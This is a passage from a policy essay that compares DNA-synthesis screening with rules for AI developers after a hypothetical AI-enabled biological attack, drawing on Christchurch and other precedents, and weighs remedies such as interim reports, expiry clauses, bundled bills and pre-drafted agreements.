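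The letter, which GEN printed in full, asks Congress to make DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines check orders and customers, but it requests no rules for AI developers. Suppliers would also have to keep sales records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the checks.

The signatories picked a sensible target, because screening works against an attacker who uses an open-weight model, a textbook or a trained friend, and AI safeguards don't. They also make this point in the letter, writing that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) add in *Competitive Compliance* that free software has made compliance much cheaper.

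The objection is that AI companies are asking someone else to deal with a danger they helped to create. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the executives' "own technology has helped create" the threat. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, accepts the case for screening but not as a substitute for action by AI companies. He says screening may sometimes fail, so other controls are necessary, and "That's where the AI companies are going to have to step up" (quoted in WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening*). Christine Wormuth of NTI calls screening critical but only one of several guardrails.

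Relman is right about the arithmetic. If attackers look for lax suppliers, screening in the worked example stops only a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and an AI rule would stop some of the rest. AI developers' current safeguards against weapons questions are also largely voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, complains that no law required Anthropic to block the chats in five worrying biology cases it disclosed in September.

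The letter was not necessarily an attempt to avoid regulation. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* reports that in the same week OpenAI proposed federal vetting of AI models that was stricter than the plan in a recent executive order. Some companies that would have to pay for screening also signed the letter. Their support is partly self-interested, since large suppliers that already screen would gain if their competitors had to. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes a rule to suit itself.

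The letter could weaken support for AI rules even if everyone who signed it was sincere. Screening is inexpensive and easy to accept, and the carbon-tax experiments suggest that offering such a measure can reduce support for a more burdensome policy on the same problem. Screening would then crowd out AI rules, the reverse of the usual worry. Giving up the AI rule for screening would be a bad trade if AI multiplies an attacker's chances by ten and attackers seek out lax suppliers, because under those conditions the AI rule in the worked example prevents more attacks than screening does. Congress has so far passed neither measure.

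### Guns and online platforms after Christchurch

New Zealand acted on both a weapon and a technology after a single attack. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. People uploaded copies faster than the platforms could delete them, so live streaming could easily have become the main subject of regulation.

Twenty-six days after the attack, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic firearms, and the police bought back about 56,000 guns by the end of the year. Two months after the attack, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content. New Zealand passed a binding law on such material in late 2021.

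The two responses hardly competed. One went through Parliament and the other through diplomacy, partly because New Zealand could ban a rifle on its own but had little power over American companies. After an AI-enabled attack, a country without major AI developers could similarly pass a national law on DNA suppliers and seek an international agreement on models. The United States would have less reason to split its response this way, since it has jurisdiction over both DNA suppliers and AI developers.

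New Zealand's response to the Christchurch attack only partly reassures supporters of DNA screening. The public knew within hours what guns the attacker had used, whereas Canadians still didn't know what guns were used at Tumbler Ridge eight months after that attack. Rifles are also at least as noticeable as a live stream. New Zealand's register of who owns which gun is a better comparison with screening, because both are administrative controls that few people think about. Parliament voted for the register in June 2020, and it opened in June 2023, more than four years after the attack.

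### Remedies

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that crises often produce "governance of some kind" but do not reliably produce good governance. It attributes much of the difference to preparation. Several remedies could make a well-aimed response more likely, and the earlier cases give some idea of how well each would work.

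#### Investigate before making rules permanent

An independent investigation could establish how the chatbot, the supplier and the police each contributed to the attack before legislators decide what caused it. The investigators should not all come from an AI agency, because it would focus most on AI.

Waiting for a full investigation is unrealistic, however. The FBI took about six years to trace the anthrax letters to a flask. New Zealand's Royal Commission on the Christchurch attack took more than a year and a half, and found serious faults in how the police had handled the gunman's firearms licence. Parliament had passed the gun ban long before then. An investigation doesn't prevent hasty rules either, as the response to the crash of TWA flight 800 showed.

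A quick interim report would be more useful. American air-crash investigators usually publish basic facts within about a month and leave the cause until later. A similar report on an AI-enabled attack could name the type of model, the source of the materials and any ignored warnings. In the forecast, finding the DNA supplier raises the probability of a screening law from 45 to 75 per cent, a bigger change than most of the drops in the carbon-tax experiments. But investigators can trace an order only if the supplier kept a record of it, so the record-keeping requested in the June letter would help even if the checks failed.

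Attribution can also go wrong. Chatham House notes that disputed accounts of the origin of COVID-19 fed political division and conspiracy theories. It recommends joint investigations by several countries. These would be harder to dismiss as one government's excuse, but they would probably be slower.

#### Expiry and review clauses

A law that expires after a few years forces legislators to decide again, when they are calmer, whether to keep it. An expiry date would have suited the limit on liquids in airline carry-on bags.

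Expiry dates have a discouraging record in the United States. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The chemical plant programme did expire, and it was probably more useful than many rules that survived. Rules survive expiry dates when they have political support, whether or not they work.

An expiry clause would suit an AI rule adopted in a hurry. The rule could lapse after three years unless officials publish tests showing how many would-be attackers its safeguards stop. A regular review would suit a screening law better, because such laws have been studied for longer and suppliers need to know that their spending on compliance won't be wasted. After such a review, EU legislators replaced their law on explosives precursors with a stricter one, without a gap between the two.

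#### Bundled bills

Legislators could put AI rules and DNA screening into one bill, so that support for the popular AI rules also gets the obscure screening rules passed. This worked for pathogen controls in 1996 and for cockpit doors in 2001. It has not worked so far in New Zealand, where a dispute over other parts of the Gene Technology Bill stalled the screening rules.

Whether to combine the AI rule and screening in one bill depends on how likely screening is to pass alone. Suppose investigators find the chat log but not the supplier, and the forecast chance of passing is 75 per cent for the AI rule and 45 per cent for screening. If the AI rule would cut attacks by 20 per cent and screening would cut them by 50 per cent, and the two votes are independent, separate bills give an expected cut of about 34 per cent. A combined bill, which would cut attacks by 60 per cent, does better if its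 chance of passing is above 57 per cent, which seems achievable. If investigators do find the supplier, each bill has a 75 per cent chance alone and the combined bill would need a 78 per cent chance, so there would be little reason to risk losing screening in a dispute about AI.

A combined law also needs parts that can survive separately. The framework that came out of the 2023 AI order lost its original legal basis when the president revoked the whole order. A bill could reduce that risk by giving screening its own section and budget, so that a later Congress could keep screening while repealing the rest.

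#### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House proposes that governments negotiate the main obligations, wording and enforcement method of "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis, then adopt the agreements when one occurs. The agreements would be modular, so that governments could pick the parts that fit the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce them. The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to another group of chemicals. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough countries would agree to it.

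At home, governments would also define trigger conditions in advance. If one were met, officials would gain temporary powers, for example to demand data from companies or restrict a system's operation, and courts and legislators would watch for abuse.

The earlier cases support the idea better than the other remedies, since Japan's chemical weapons law and the American pathogen controls both came quickly from work officials had already done. The stalled fertiliser rule shows that a draft is not enough. Kigali is also an easy case, because nobody was trying to defeat the treaty.

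Preparation could make the bias towards AI worse if only AI specialists prepare. Many of the tools Chatham House recommends are for AI itself, such as shutdown protocols for models and "circuit breakers" that interrupt dangerous outputs. A government that had drafted rules for those tools but none for DNA synthesis would find it even easier to regulate models after a biological attack. The modular design could avoid this if one module required synthesis screening, another covered safeguards on models, and a third covered reports to the police. Governments could then wait for the investigators' interim report before choosing which to adopt first.
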